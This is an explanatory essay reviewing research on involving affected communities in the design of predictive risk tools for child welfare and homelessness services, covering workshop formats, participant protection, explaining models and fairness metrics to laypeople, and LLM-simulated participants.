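The child welfare and homelessness studies both tried to protect people who had something to lose by speaking, and they did it differently.

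| | Stapleton and colleagues | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Seven groups of four to seven | 21 one-to-one sessions |
| Total recorded time | 10.5 hours | About 38 hours |
| Recorded time per participant | 18 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Pay | $50 | $60 |
| How affected people and workers heard each other | Comments left in shared documents, and some mixed groups | Selected comments, passed on without names |

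Stapleton and colleagues consulted parents while planning the study, reserved two of the seven workshops for parents, and asked leaders of the parents' organisation to help run them. A mother with an open case takes a risk if she criticises caseworkers in front of one. The leaders' presence probably reassured people who had no reason to trust a university. It may also have made it harder to say, for instance, that a caseworker had been right to step in.

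Separate workshops prevent parents and caseworkers from debating each other directly. Two workshops of up to seven people could have held all 14 participants who described themselves as affected parents, so few of them may have spoken directly to a caseworker during the workshops. A parent could read that workers fear blame for overriding a high score, but she could not ask a worker what he would do with her file and a score of 19.

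Kuo and colleagues went further and met each participant alone, because they expected people to hold back in front of others. After each participant had commented on a design choice, the researcher showed them a few anonymous remarks from other groups and asked for a reaction. People gave their own view first, so the remarks could not shape it. A homeless participant could also contradict a county worker without meeting one face to face. But the researchers chose which remarks to share, and the people who made them never heard the responses. People who meet a researcher one at a time also cannot discover that they share a complaint and organise around it, as the Norwegian metalworkers did.

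Harrington and colleagues' recordings from Chicago offer some support for the one-to-one format. Residents told a neighbour more detailed and personal stories than they told the whole table. But the format takes a lot of work. Kuo and colleagues recorded six times as much conversation per participant as the child welfare team, and someone had to conduct, transcribe and code all of it.

Both teams also limited how much people had to reveal. Stapleton and colleagues asked whether an agency had ever investigated a participant, and otherwise let people choose whether to bring up their own history. They feared that a question such as "Have your children ever been in foster care?" would press someone into reliving the experience. As a result, they could not say how many participants had been in care or adopted as children.

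In the homelessness study, participants discussed a series of comic strips about a fictional applicant of unspecified gender. They could say what this character might fear without saying that they had feared it themselves. This is a gentle way to handle a stigmatised subject, but a listener cannot always tell whether a participant is remembering or guessing. Participants may still become upset with either method, so a facilitator needs a plan, such as a break, a private conversation and the name of someone to call afterwards.

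For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents in New York City three times each instead of holding workshops. (The abstract gives the total as 39 interviews, although three each would make 36.) The city's child welfare agency had used a predictive model to class these parents as high-risk. Washington also read more than 1,200 pages of contracts, policies and technical reports about the model. Repeat interviews give participants time to decide how much to trust the interviewer and to correct what they said earlier.

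The parents described coercive investigations, some of which followed domestic violence. Several also said that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. A parent might hesitate to mention that advantage in a group of people who had only suffered from the system. The parents could not see the decisions that the model informed, so they could not tell whether a caseworker's demand came from a score or from the caseworker's own judgment. Their accounts are better evidence of what it is like to live under suspicion than of what the model did. Because Washington was studying experience, the interviews did not give parents a chance to work out together what the model should do instead.

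### What participants get back

Researchers and agencies can take a community's knowledge, publish or use it, and never return, which is usually called extraction. Harrington and colleagues saw its after-effects in a second Chicago project, a series of five workshops on health with 13 Black residents of a low-income housing complex for older people. One resident, speaking of the university that had sent the researchers, recalled a time when "Northwestern would use us for studies but we couldn't get medical help". Others said that earlier teams had collected their data and disappeared.

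This history affected what residents were willing to say. They had complaints about the building, including mould in the carpets, but feared that management would refuse to renew their leases, and at first they suspected the researchers of being on management's side. Holding the workshops where they lived probably added to these worries. Kuo and colleagues let participants choose whether to meet in person or remotely, and the homeless participants spoke to them on campus, by video or by phone.

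Residents also found the coloured pencils and markers childish, and one compared the exercise to colouring books for small children. The instruction to brainstorm without limits made little sense to people whose problems came from a lack of money. The residents eventually produced a petition to the housing authority. Harrington and colleagues conclude that organisers should value a practical result like this as much as new technology, and accept partial stories instead of pressing for complete ones.

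The researchers also tried to give something back to residents. Before the health workshops, members of the team spent months volunteering at the centre, handing out food and attending meetings. Afterwards they gave residents a one-page summary with a list of local health services. After the city technology workshops, they introduced residents to officials, and the lead researcher successfully argued for an annual grant for small community organisations. Universities seldom reward this work. Residents still questioned the researchers' motives, even though two of the three are Black women from working-class families. Residents also began to ask for favours, such as campus tours and help at a food pantry.

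Pay is the simplest thing to offer participants in return, and in these studies it was modest. Stapleton and colleagues paid about $27 to $30 an hour, counting the two short surveys. Kuo and colleagues paid about $33, as recommended by county staff with experience of such sessions. Too large a sum can make it hard for someone without money to refuse a distressing conversation, which is a fair reason for caution. But it is a weaker reason for paying a parent less than a consultant who supplies the same kind of expertise, and Harrington and colleagues suggest paying residents as co-designers. Money is hardly an obstacle, since payments to participants, if everyone accepted them, totaled $1,750 in the child welfare workshops and $1,260 in the homelessness study.

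Organisers who work in several places also have to decide what equal pay means. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) ran hour-long workshops in which people explained what makes a picture of a familiar object accurate. They paid blind and partially sighted participants in Britain £75 and participants from two Indian states 500 rupees (roughly £5). This gap is much wider than the difference in living costs.

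Participants can also receive credit in return for their work, but naming them can put them at risk. Stapleton and colleagues removed participants' names, partly because agencies might retaliate against workers who spoke out. They acknowledge that academics may therefore get credit for participants' ideas. An organiser could ask each person, after the session and again before publication, whether they want their name on their contributions.

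### Children, care leavers and people who stay away

Child welfare agencies exist to protect children, but Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18. Their invitation mentioned people who had been in the system when they were young, yet only one participant was known to have grown up in foster care and one to have been adopted. Parents cannot fill this gap because, although a needless removal harms both parent and child, the child suffers most when an agency fails to act on real abuse. The New Zealand workshops of 2020 included young people who had been in care, which suggests that organisers can reach this group if they set out to. In the homelessness study the youngest participant was 26, although one of the service providers worked with young people.

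Hospitals face the same problem with patients who are too young or too ill to be consulted. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano et al., 2026) discusses AI systems that record voice and video while emergency department staff try to save a child's life. The recordings can be used to document treatment, assess the team and train further models. Other researchers have already used short clips of emergency patients to predict who will need admission. De Masi and colleagues argue that engineers, researchers and institutions have designed these systems largely without the clinicians, parents and children being recorded.

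A parent in that room cannot give meaningful consent. De Masi and colleagues propose that the hospital contact the family within 48 hours, explain each possible use of the footage separately, and allow only the most restricted use until the family agrees to more. Even then, the parents are deciding for their child, and a three-year-old in the footage may learn at eighteen that a company trained its product on it. They therefore want parents, specialists in children's ethics and, where appropriate, young people to sit on the bodies that govern such systems.

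The adults also disagree with one another. De Masi and colleagues review research in which some parents found live video of their child's care reassuring, while about half of doctors in one survey opposed recording consultations, many for fear of lawsuits. If a workshop included only parents, they might ask for access to everything, while doctors on their own might ask for no recording at all. De Masi and colleagues argue from existing literature, informed by their own work with hospitals and families, and have not yet tested whether families would welcome a message about footage two days after an emergency.

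People who distrust researchers are the hardest to count, because most of them never reply. The mother who questioned the lead researcher's motives in the child welfare workshops had still joined the call. Those who share her suspicion and didn't join may hold stronger views, or may have decided that nothing they say will matter. Researchers who volunteer for months can win some of them over. An organiser can also let a community group hold a discussion without researchers and decide what to pass on. Others will still refuse, and an agency should not treat their absence as consent.

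### Professionals who speak for families

Lawyers, therapists and heads of charities are much easier to recruit than parents. They can attend during working hours, need less protection from distress, and have seen hundreds of cases, while a parent has seen one. Kuo and colleagues valued the non-profit workers for this overview of what the housing model did across the region. Agencies also have another reason to invite professionals, who are familiar to them and often depend on them for funding. Allegheny County, for example, has treated service providers as part of the "community" it consults.

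Professionals and families can want different things without noticing it. Participants in the child welfare workshops were split over abolition. An organiser who had invited only the most critical professionals would have reported a more radical demand than several parents made, while one who had heard only the professionals who saw some benefit in risk models would have reported too mild a demand.

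Professionals may also underestimate the people they serve. A county worker in the homelessness study doubted that homeless people could say anything about the model, as opposed to the housing programme. Homeless participants went on to criticise the model's objective and the events it predicted. One of them said staff should not be the only ones to speak because "they get to go home and sleep at night."

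Some people belong to both groups. Many parents in the child welfare study had become advocates, and mental health services employ peer specialists, who draw on their own experience of illness or recovery to support others. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) argues that AI developers routinely overlook peer specialists and the people who use their services, in favour of those with more resources and technical knowledge. People in both groups are probably the best stand-ins available. But a parent who got her children back and now trains others has had a different experience from one who lost hers last month, so it is sensible to invite both.

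### Language models that play participants

A cheaper stand-in is a language model prompted to answer as, say, a mother under investigation. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with such models, drawn from 13 papers and reports and three commercial products. The promised benefits were greater speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protection of people from harm (six). Protection from harm is a strong argument in child welfare, because using a model avoids asking people to relive the removal of a child. The prospect of more diverse data is tempting too, since an organiser who has found only one former foster child could simulate twenty.

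Agnew and colleagues object that models invent facts, reflect the attitudes of the time when they were trained, represent minority opinions poorly, and produce text when researchers may need a facial expression or a pause. They concede that better technology could overcome all four problems. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so it is unclear how much of this criticism still applies.

One reason to expect simulated participants to keep sounding somewhat like outsiders is that much of what people write about a group comes from outside it. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. On questions about life with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly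 closer to outsiders' imitations than to answers from people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. When one model was asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect varied between groups and nearly vanished in tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive. But case files and news reports about investigated mothers also come mostly from other people, so a model simulating one of these mothers may well answer as a caseworker would.

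Johnson and colleagues found a similar error when they compared their participants' criteria with a list from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The two lists largely matched for a traditional saree from Kerala. But for a braille notetaker, an electronic device that blind people read by touch, GPT-4o's list required a display for visual feedback. A newer model might not make this mistake, but an organiser who had consulted only GPT-4o could not have noticed it.

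Letting people shape their own AI stand-in seems a promising remedy, but Fell (2026) warns that taking part can itself create unearned trust. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people in Britain helped build agents to answer for them about household energy. Each completed a survey, then corrected and tested the agent's description of them in an interview of about an hour. Most came to feel that the agent represented them well, but when person and agent answered new questions separately, their answers matched only in part. The agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. The sample is tiny, and few people have firm views on energy tariffs, so a parent might correct an agent about child removal much more sharply. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) also reports evidence against assuming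 that simulated populations share the attitudes of real ones.

Agnew and colleagues also raise an objection about power, which greater accuracy would not answer. A participant can withhold information, walk out, complain to a newspaper or refuse to let the organisers use her name. With a simulated parent, whoever wrote the prompt controls all of these choices. *Justice After Identity* (2026) applies the point to public bodies, arguing that a government with a duty to consult a community cannot meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say. If an organiser wants only to learn where a score misleads, a good simulation could supply some of the answers, but it does not help if parents have a right to a say.

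Simulated participants are more defensible as a way to rehearse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, gave 21 researchers a program for testing interview questions on simulated people before interviewing real ones. The researchers spotted gaps in their questions, reconsidered whom to recruit and prepared follow-ups, though the improvements they perceived only partly matched the changes they made. They also noticed that the simulated people were too cooperative, which could hide a badly worded question. An organiser could use such a program to find a confusing explanation of a risk score before presenting it to parents. It will be less useful for practising how to respond when a parent goes quiet or asks who will read the transcript.

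## How can a predictive model be explained to people without technical training?

People in a workshop can criticise only the design choices they can see. A questionnaire's design is mostly visible, because anyone who has filled one in has seen the questions. In the county where Kuo and colleagues studied homelessness services, staff once used a questionnaire to decide who got housing first, and service providers could discuss at least once a year whether to add questions. The county then replaced it with a predictive risk model whose design choices were buried in long technical reports. Even the outreach workers who ran the model did not know how it weighed a person's records. One of them said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

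Kuo and colleagues turned those reports into comicboards, partly finished comic strips that each explain one design choice and leave a panel for the participant to fill. Participants criticized the model in detail, a better result than most experiments on lay understanding of statistics would suggest. The difference is probably due to what the researchers asked people to understand.

### A score for a place in the queue

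Kuo and colleagues give the housing tool a pseudonym, but the technical reports they cite describe Allegheny County's tool, so it belongs to the same county that scores calls to its child protection hotline. The homes that become available there can house fewer than half of the people and families who are homeless, a shortfall of more than a thousand people a year. The county complained that its old questionnaire took a long time, invited inaccurate answers to intimate questions (such as whether the applicant had exchanged sex for money), and could force people to relive bad experiences.

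The model uses government records instead. A worker checks that the applicant is eligible and presses a button. The program then collects the person's records and estimates how likely three events are over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless:

- more than four visits to an emergency room
- at least one stay in a psychiatric ward paid for by Medicaid
- at least one booking into jail

It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, and the worker puts the applicant on the waiting lists that match the score. A higher score means a higher risk of harm and a better chance of housing. If the county has held data on someone for less than 90 days, or a worker thinks the score misrepresents the person, the worker can use a revised version of the questionnaire.

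All three events are proxy outcomes. The county wants to know who will come to harm on the street, but it predicts events in hospital and jail records because those are the data it has.

### Eight boards

Each board covers one stage in building a model and tells part of the story of Jamie, a fictional applicant. The captions are short because many homeless people have difficulty reading. The table paraphrases the question on each board and the design that the researchers revealed afterwards.

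| Board | Open question | What the last panel reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | How should the county decide who gets housing first? | Staff take advice from a computer, based on the risk of harm |
| Data curation | What personal information should the computer consider? | Information of ten kinds, not including race |
| Model definition | Which situations should count towards the risk score? | Psychiatric stays, jail bookings, emergency room visits |
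| Training | How might the computer get things wrong? | It is fairly accurate for 4,000 people in past records |
| Testing | What would it mean for the computer to succeed? | It performs better than the previous tool |
| Deployment | How should the county use the scores? | Jamie waits behind people with higher scores |
| Feedback | How else could the county hear from Jamie? | A phone line and interviews by independent researchers |
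| Problem formulation | How else could the computer help homeless people? | Nothing: the panel stays open |

The opening panels of the board about model definition explain that the computer uses personal information to predict "challenging situations" that an applicant may face, calculates a score from them, and that people with higher scores are more likely to get housing. The next panel contains only the question of which situations should count. Suppose a participant who has slept rough answers "being attacked, freezing, an infection nobody treats". The researcher writes this down and shows the participant a few anonymous answers from other people. The researcher then uncovers the last panel, which lists the county's three events, and asks for a comparison. The participant can see that being attacked is not among them. Participants can notice this without knowing anything about regression,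 and in doing so they criticize the proxy outcome, which a model's designers usually choose among themselves.

Asking people for their own answers before showing them the county's list probably matters a good deal. Someone who saw the list first might argue about whether jail belongs on it and never think of assault.

Problem formulation normally comes first in building a model, but Kuo and colleagues showed the board about it last. The county had been using the tool for over two years, and the researchers thought people would have more to say about alternatives once they understood the tool. For a tool that nobody has built yet, they suggest organisers could start with this board and use the last panel of each of the other boards to show proposed designs.

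### What participants found wrong with the model

The 21 participants had at most about 13 minutes for each board, but they found a lot to criticise. Some objected to ranking people at all, because they considered housing a right. Others accepted that the county had to choose but thought it had chosen the wrong objective. A formerly homeless man said the model seemed to favour people "causing problems for others in society" over those who suffer inwardly. A service provider similarly pointed out that psychiatric stays and the other predicted events are expensive for public institutions, so the model may measure cost to those institutions more than harm to the person. The provider would have judged the tool by whether people kept their homes and found satisfying work.

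Participants also doubted that the three events track harm even roughly. County workers expected that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One worker described a person who visits every week for two years, then stops because he has moved into a tent. His record looks better even though his health is probably worse. A service provider thought that someone with many years on the street could be far safer than a 25-year-old woman who is newly alone there and would score close to the bottom.

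Participants often criticized the data from experience. One man went to hospital in severe pain and left without treatment because staff searched him three times for drugs. A woman said doctors had missed her cancer because they assumed she wanted free opioids. People with such histories avoid hospitals, so the model's data contain less evidence that they are ill. Free clinics may keep no records for the county to collect, and people hiding from a violent partner may give false details. Records also go out of date. The woman with cancer had first needed housing as a former foster child without family, and now needed it because she was too ill to work. A county worker added that the county had since begun to look for homeless people instead of waiting for them to phone, so past applicants differed from present ones, a problem statisticians call dataset shift.

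Participants disagreed about whether the model should ignore race. A service provider who learned that it does asked how the county could call it equitable. A homeless participant who identified as African American thought race should make no difference, because "everybody has their battles".

Many others in the county shared the worker's doubt that homeless people could comment on the model. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider pattern in which people trust AI too much and workers' knowledge too little. Judging by these sessions, the county's doubters were wrong, because several of the criticisms are specific enough for an analyst to check, for example by looking at whether emergency visits by homeless people rise on cold nights.

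It is less clear how much the comicboards helped. Kuo and colleagues had no comparison group that discussed the model in an ordinary interview, and they say a controlled test is still needed. County workers already used the tool every day and might have said much the same without a comic strip. Participants also identified ways the model could go wrong but could not say how often it does. A model can rank people fairly well even if some emergency visits happen because of the weather. The boards give no error rates, so participants could not weigh the tool's faults against its successes or against the faults of the old questionnaire.

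The explanations were also somewhat useful outside the design work. The woman with cancer decided to send the county her medical documents because she now knew they might affect her chances. An outreach worker planned to be more open with applicants about what their scores meant. Some service providers contacted the county to press for improvements.

### Diagrams and failure cards

Comicboards show the choices behind a model. Organisers who want people to discuss something else need a different kind of explanation.

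Stapleton and colleagues used a flow diagram of the decisions in a child welfare case. The diagram takes only minutes to explain, and it suits a discussion of whether an agency should use a score at all. But a parent who has seen only the diagram cannot object to the choice of variables or to a cut-off.

Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) based *AI Failure Cards* on harm done by the same housing tool. Two local service providers, who became co-authors of the paper, used their own contacts to collect 45 accounts of people the tool had failed. The team grouped these accounts, drawing on published lists of AI failures, and drew a comic for each kind of failure. The card on problematic proxies, for instance, shows what happens when the predicted events do not match a person's need, and ends with a question. A second set of cards explains how the tool works, and a third suggests possible responses.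 In workshops with homeless people, frontline workers and policy advocates, participants said the cards helped them understand the causes of these failures. They also described what they already did about them, such as contesting decisions.

The cards give people words for complaints that they might otherwise put down to bad luck or an unhelpful clerk. They are a poor guide to how well the tool works overall, because the service providers were looking for people it had harmed, and 45 such people could exist whether the model was excellent or terrible. Nobody collected stories of people who got a flat sooner because of their score. According to *CommunityAI*, an undated page from Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center, the project has since spread to social work teaching in Pittsburgh and to partner organisations in other states.

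### Can people read an error table?

People need numbers to judge how often a model is wrong, usually in a table like the one that sorted the invented 1,000 calls into right and wrong predictions. Specialists call this table a confusion matrix and label its cells "true positive", "false positive" and so on. *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether laypeople can read one, using the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will re-offend.

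The study began with seven interviews and a survey of 102 people. All seven interviewees and 98% of the people surveyed had trouble with the terms. One interviewee knew "positive" from the doctor's office and could not tell whether it now meant that the computer had labelled someone high risk or that the person had re-offended. About half were unsure which direction to read the table in. Some felt stupid, and one thought that whoever had presented the data this way should lose their job.

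The researchers then drew up alternatives and randomly assigned each of 483 online participants to one of five displays of the same data. Each person answered 11 questions. The easiest asked for a number in the table, and the hardest asked how likely the tool was to label a new defendant as high risk.

| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | "Easy to understand", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table with technical terms | 6.7 | 2.9 |
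| Same table with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Most of the improvement came from plain labels, such as "labelled high risk but did not re-offend" in place of "false positive". Such labels are free to use, and workshops have no good reason to avoid them. The flow chart added another 0.7 correct answers, but the evidence for this is weaker because the researchers tried three new drawings and only this one made a clear overall difference. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications (2022)* describes a later project that made two models easier to compare by putting the flow chart and bar chart side by side and adding totals.

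Even with plain labels, people found some questions hard, including two that sound almost alike: what percentage of those who did not re-offend were labelled high risk, and what percentage of those labelled high risk did not re-offend? For the 1,000 calls, the equivalent answers are 16% and 70%, and both describe the same 140 families. A facilitator with time for only one number about error should probably give the count of 140 families instead of a percentage, alongside the 60 whose children a court later removed.

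The people in this experiment were paid online workers who could earn up to $2 extra for correct answers. A parent in a workshop has more at stake but may be tired or upset. She usually cannot go back over a display in silence for seven minutes, but she can ask questions.

Interactive demonstrations let people change an input and see how the score responds. If a participant adds a jail booking to Jamie's file and the score jumps from 4 to 7, she sees the effect of that change, which neither a comic strip nor an error table would show. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which interactive explanations improved comprehension among non-experts but took more time. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes another design, which lets users move between many possible models, some of which miss more re-offenders while others wrongly flag more people. The results appear as an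 error table or as plain text. Seeing a range of models makes it obvious that somebody chose the balance between the two kinds of mistake, which is easy to overlook when an agency presents one finished model.

### Fairness rules are harder

Agencies often say they have checked a model for fairness, and there are several incompatible ways to do so. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the public understands three common ones. They presented each as a rule for a hiring manager, without mentioning algorithms.

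The simplest fairness rule, demographic parity, requires women to make up the same share of job offers as of applicants. Equal opportunity compares a hiring manager's mistakes about men with those about women, and it has two versions. One requires the manager to make offers to equal shares of unqualified men and unqualified women. The other requires the manager to turn down equal shares of qualified men and qualified women. Equalised odds requires both.

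In the first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity and answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions correctly. For the second, the researchers added pictures and randomly assigned each of 349 people one of the fairness rules, treating the two versions of equal opportunity as separate rules. The average score was 53% of the maximum. Seven of the nine original questions offered only two answers, so a person who guessed every answer would have got nearly half of them right. Compared with that, 53% is a poor result, even though experts had written the explanations for a lay audience.

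The rule about qualified people who miss out was the hardest to understand. Participants scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity, though the comparison is rough because the researchers dropped questions that worked badly and kept only four for this rule. Several participants could not see why a manager would turn down qualified candidates at all. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. This is a problem for workshops because the families and tenants whom public agencies score often have less schooling than the professionals taking part with them.

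In the first survey, 57 of 146 people also admitted to using their own idea of fairness, alone or mixed with the rule they were given, and they did much worse. Researchers have to count this as an error in a survey, but in a workshop, a participant's own idea of fairness may be the most useful thing she contributes, as long as the facilitator notices that she is no longer discussing the agency's rule.

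These results are compatible with those from the comicboards because the two studies set different tasks. Kuo and colleagues asked people whether jail bookings are a good sign of danger on the street, which they could answer from experience, while Saha and colleagues asked participants to apply an unfamiliar definition to a hypothetical case. Organisers can expect good criticism of objectives, proxies and records after a short explanation. Explaining error rates and fairness rules takes more time, plain counts and probably several attempts.

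### Clear explanations can reduce trust

Much of the demand for explanation comes from agencies that hope it will make people trust their tools. But Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* that a good explanation of a biased model makes people trust the model less.

In one survey, 818 people, few of them experts, answered questions about a model that recommends whether to approve loans. The model was biased against women, and in one test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven decisions, with a picture for each showing how factors such as age, occupation and sex had influenced the result. Different groups saw different kinds of picture. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias.

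Three controlled comparisons support this explanation:

- Adding explicit values to a vague picture improved understanding considerably. It also made people slightly more aware of bias and slightly less trusting.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one, while keeping a clear picture, raised trust.
- Changing the picture so that the bias was harder to notice also raised trust a little, although the model was as biased as before and people understood it about equally well by the researchers' measure.

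The last result is a problem for anyone who judges a workshop by whether participants leave with more confidence in the tool. An agency can raise confidence by improving either the model or the picture, and improving the picture takes less work. However, the effects were small, and the bias in this case was unusually easy to spot because the picture showed sex as a factor. Allegheny's child welfare and housing models do not use race. If their other variables disadvantage Black families, a picture of the factors behind one score will not have a bar labelled "race" to reveal it.

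People are also bad judges of their own understanding. In the loan surveys, how well people thought they understood the model was only weakly related to how well they did. In the larger survey by Saha and colleagues, confidence was unrelated to scores. Shen and colleagues' flow chart led to better answers, but people didn't find it any easier. Facilitators will therefore learn very little by asking "Does that make sense?" and seeing people nod. A lack of objections doesn't show understanding either. Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a rule least also tended to dislike it least, although the link was weak in their larger survey.

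### Whoever draws the comic chooses what people can question

Kuo and colleagues took the content of their boards from the county's technical reports and checked it with the county in several meetings. This was a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but it also meant that participants saw the tool largely as the county described it. The board on testing included the claim that the tool "performs better than the previously used tool" but no figures, and a county worker asked, "Whose version of better is that?" The worker had spotted the problem but could do little about it without the evaluation itself.

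The questions on the boards can also narrow the discussion. The last board asks how else the computer could help, which assumes that there will be a computer, and no board asks whether the county should do without one. Some participants rejected ranking anyway, but a shyer person may answer only what is on the page. The boards also leave out how much each of the three events counts towards the score, and they do not mention the alternative questionnaire. One homeless participant brought up the questionnaire regardless, and said that being "a really good test taker" had been the way in. People can fill a gap like that from experience, but they cannot supply the weights of the events because they have never seen them.

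Tang and colleagues addressed this problem by having service providers help make the cards, which produced a much more critical account of the same tool. But this only passes the choice to different people. Someone who has seen only the failure cards may think the tool does nothing but harm, while the agency's own presentation would leave the opposite impression. An organiser could show both, and ask an advocate and a county analyst to mark what each thinks the other has left out. The organiser can then note on the board any facts they disagree about.

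Simplification can cause errors, and the board on model definition contains several. It gives one of the three events as "4+" emergency visits, but the paper describes the model as predicting more than four, so exactly four visits would count for Jamie on the board but not in the model. The board also omits the condition that Medicaid must have paid for the psychiatric stay, which a participant might well have objected to had she known. It explains the score by the "severity" of the predicted situations, though the model estimates how likely they are, so someone could reasonably conclude that a month in hospital counts for more than a night. The training board's evidence of accuracy comes from the same 4,000 people whose records the computer learned from, although a model can do well on those people and badly on new ones.

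It is correct to say that the model leaves out race, but this may mislead participants more than any of these slips. They may conclude that the model treats Black and White applicants alike. Participants in the child welfare workshops pointed out that other records can carry much of the same information as race.

Adding every detail to the comic would make it harder to follow. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness (2025)* cites earlier work on information overload, and *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction (2026)* notes that designers often hide measures of a model's errors to avoid it. The latter study displayed these measures to see how people coped. In a workshop, a facilitator can keep the comic short and bring a separate sheet of exact definitions for anyone who asks. Conversation also helps, because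 the facilitator can correct a misreading such as "so a longer stay gives you more points" on the spot. *Explanation Navigator (2026)* explores automating this with software that guides people away from conclusions that an explanation of a credit decision does not support.

Teaching can also unintentionally become persuasion. The same review of perceived fairness reports a study in which people thought decisions were fairer if they received clear, individual reasons, whether a human or a machine had decided. That is harmless if the reasons are good. People may also trust a method because the organisers seem competent. In *Komitee Equal Shares (2025)*, a committee that included laypeople used an algorithm to share out a budget. One member did not fully understand it but "had the feeling a lot of thought went into it". Another thought the explanations assumed too much knowledge and asked for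 more illustrations. The first member's response would look like a success in a satisfaction survey, but the second's is more likely to help the organisers improve the explanation.

A fairer test, adapted from the loan experiment, could be run before the workshop. The organisers could show a few people the explanation along with a second version of the model made deliberately worse, for example by having it ignore all medical records. If people trust both models equally, the explanation is not helping them to judge. During the workshop, a facilitator can ask participants to predict how the score of an invented applicant, Jamie, will change if Jamie stops going to hospital and moves into a tent. The facilitator can then explain again whatever people got wrong. The facilitator has to present this as a test of the comic, not of the people, because adults who already feel that officials look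 down on them will probably dislike being tested.

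## How do questions and comments become design input?

Even participants who understand a tool well enough to criticise it depend on other people to turn their criticism into design requirements, which are checkable statements of what the tool must or must not do. Developers work from these requirements, but people in workshops mostly tell stories, complain and ask questions. Researchers or agency staff translate what they say into requirements, usually after the workshop.

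One remark from the child welfare workshops of Stapleton and colleagues shows how much a comment can change as it becomes design input. The head of a private agency said that a family's six open cases are six failures by the system. She added that such a record measures the system and "doesn't tell us anything about the people."

### From a remark to a requirement

Most research teams use thematic analysis to process such remarks. They label passages of a transcript with short codes, then group the codes into themes. A researcher could accurately code this remark as "records measure the agency", "failure to help" or "wrong data", but each code would put it under a different theme.

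The speaker's views support two suggestions in the published findings. She and 11 others wanted to use the data to evaluate the child welfare system and its workers. She and four others said any model that scores families should at least include data about the agency, its workers and its services. She could not see how a tool would measure the right thing without information on who the social worker was, what help the family received and "at what dosage".

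Neither suggestion is specific enough to build from. A developer might write them up like this:

- **Requirement A:** for every earlier case, the model's data must include the services the family received, how much of each, and the worker responsible.
- **Requirement B:** every year, the agency must publish the number of families with three or more cases and the help they received between cases.

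Requirement A keeps the idea that the agency's conduct explains part of a family's history, but it still produces a score for the family. It could even backfire. If courts remove children more often after poor services, a model trained to predict removals will associate poor services with risk. A mother could then get a higher score because her caseworker never returned her calls.

Requirement B measures the system but doesn't change the existing score, so the six cases still count against the parents the next time someone calls the hotline. It also applies to the agency rather than the software, so a developer could fairly call it out of scope.

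Both versions leave out her claim that the earlier cases are not evidence about the people involved. Taken literally, that claim would require the developer to remove earlier cases from the model. It is probably too strong, and an analyst could test it by checking whether children in families with more cases have more hospital visits for injuries, much as the builders of the Allegheny tool checked their scores. But a strong link would not fully answer her, because she was also saying who was to blame, and an agency that had six chances to help a family bears some responsibility even if the family is at higher risk.

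The table shows the stages from the remark to a reply. The code and the last three stages are invented, because no agency took part in the study or was required to respond.

| Stage | What happens to the remark | Who usually decides | How the speaker could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Her words go into a transcript | Facilitator | Watch the notes on a shared screen |
| Code | "Records measure the agency" | One or two researchers | See the labels on her own passage |
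| Theme | "Use data to evaluate the system" | Research team | Help to sort the codes |
| Requirement | Publish yearly figures on repeat cases | Researchers and developers | Say whether this would satisfy her |
| Decision | Accept, change or reject | Agency managers | Read the reasons |
| Reply | A message with the decision and the reasons | Often nobody | Receive it |

Agencies often don't reply to the questions and comments they collect. In the homelessness study by Kuo and colleagues, a county worker remembered the county inviting people to discuss the housing model before its launch, but "didn't hear anything about follow up after that." A service provider remembered the same sessions and also recalled no follow-up.

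### A thousand codes, three headings

In their child welfare study, Stapleton and colleagues turned 10.5 hours of recordings into more than 1,000 codes, or one for roughly every 38 seconds of talk. In their homelessness study, Kuo and colleagues turned about 38 hours into 1,023 codes, or roughly one for every two and a quarter minutes. The difference may reflect how finely each team divided its transcripts more than how much the participants had to say, so a large number of codes is not evidence of a rich discussion.

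Kuo and colleagues then grouped their codes into 65 themes, grouped those into 10 broader themes, and finally reduced them to three: the desire for opportunities to give feedback, feedback on the tool's design, and feedback on its deployment. These three headings are so general that an organiser could have written them before meeting anyone. The county worker's story about the man who moved into a tent and stopped going to the emergency room gives a developer something specific to check, but that detail is lost when the story becomes one of hundreds of complaints under "feedback on design". A team that hands over only its top-level themes discards most of what it could have used.

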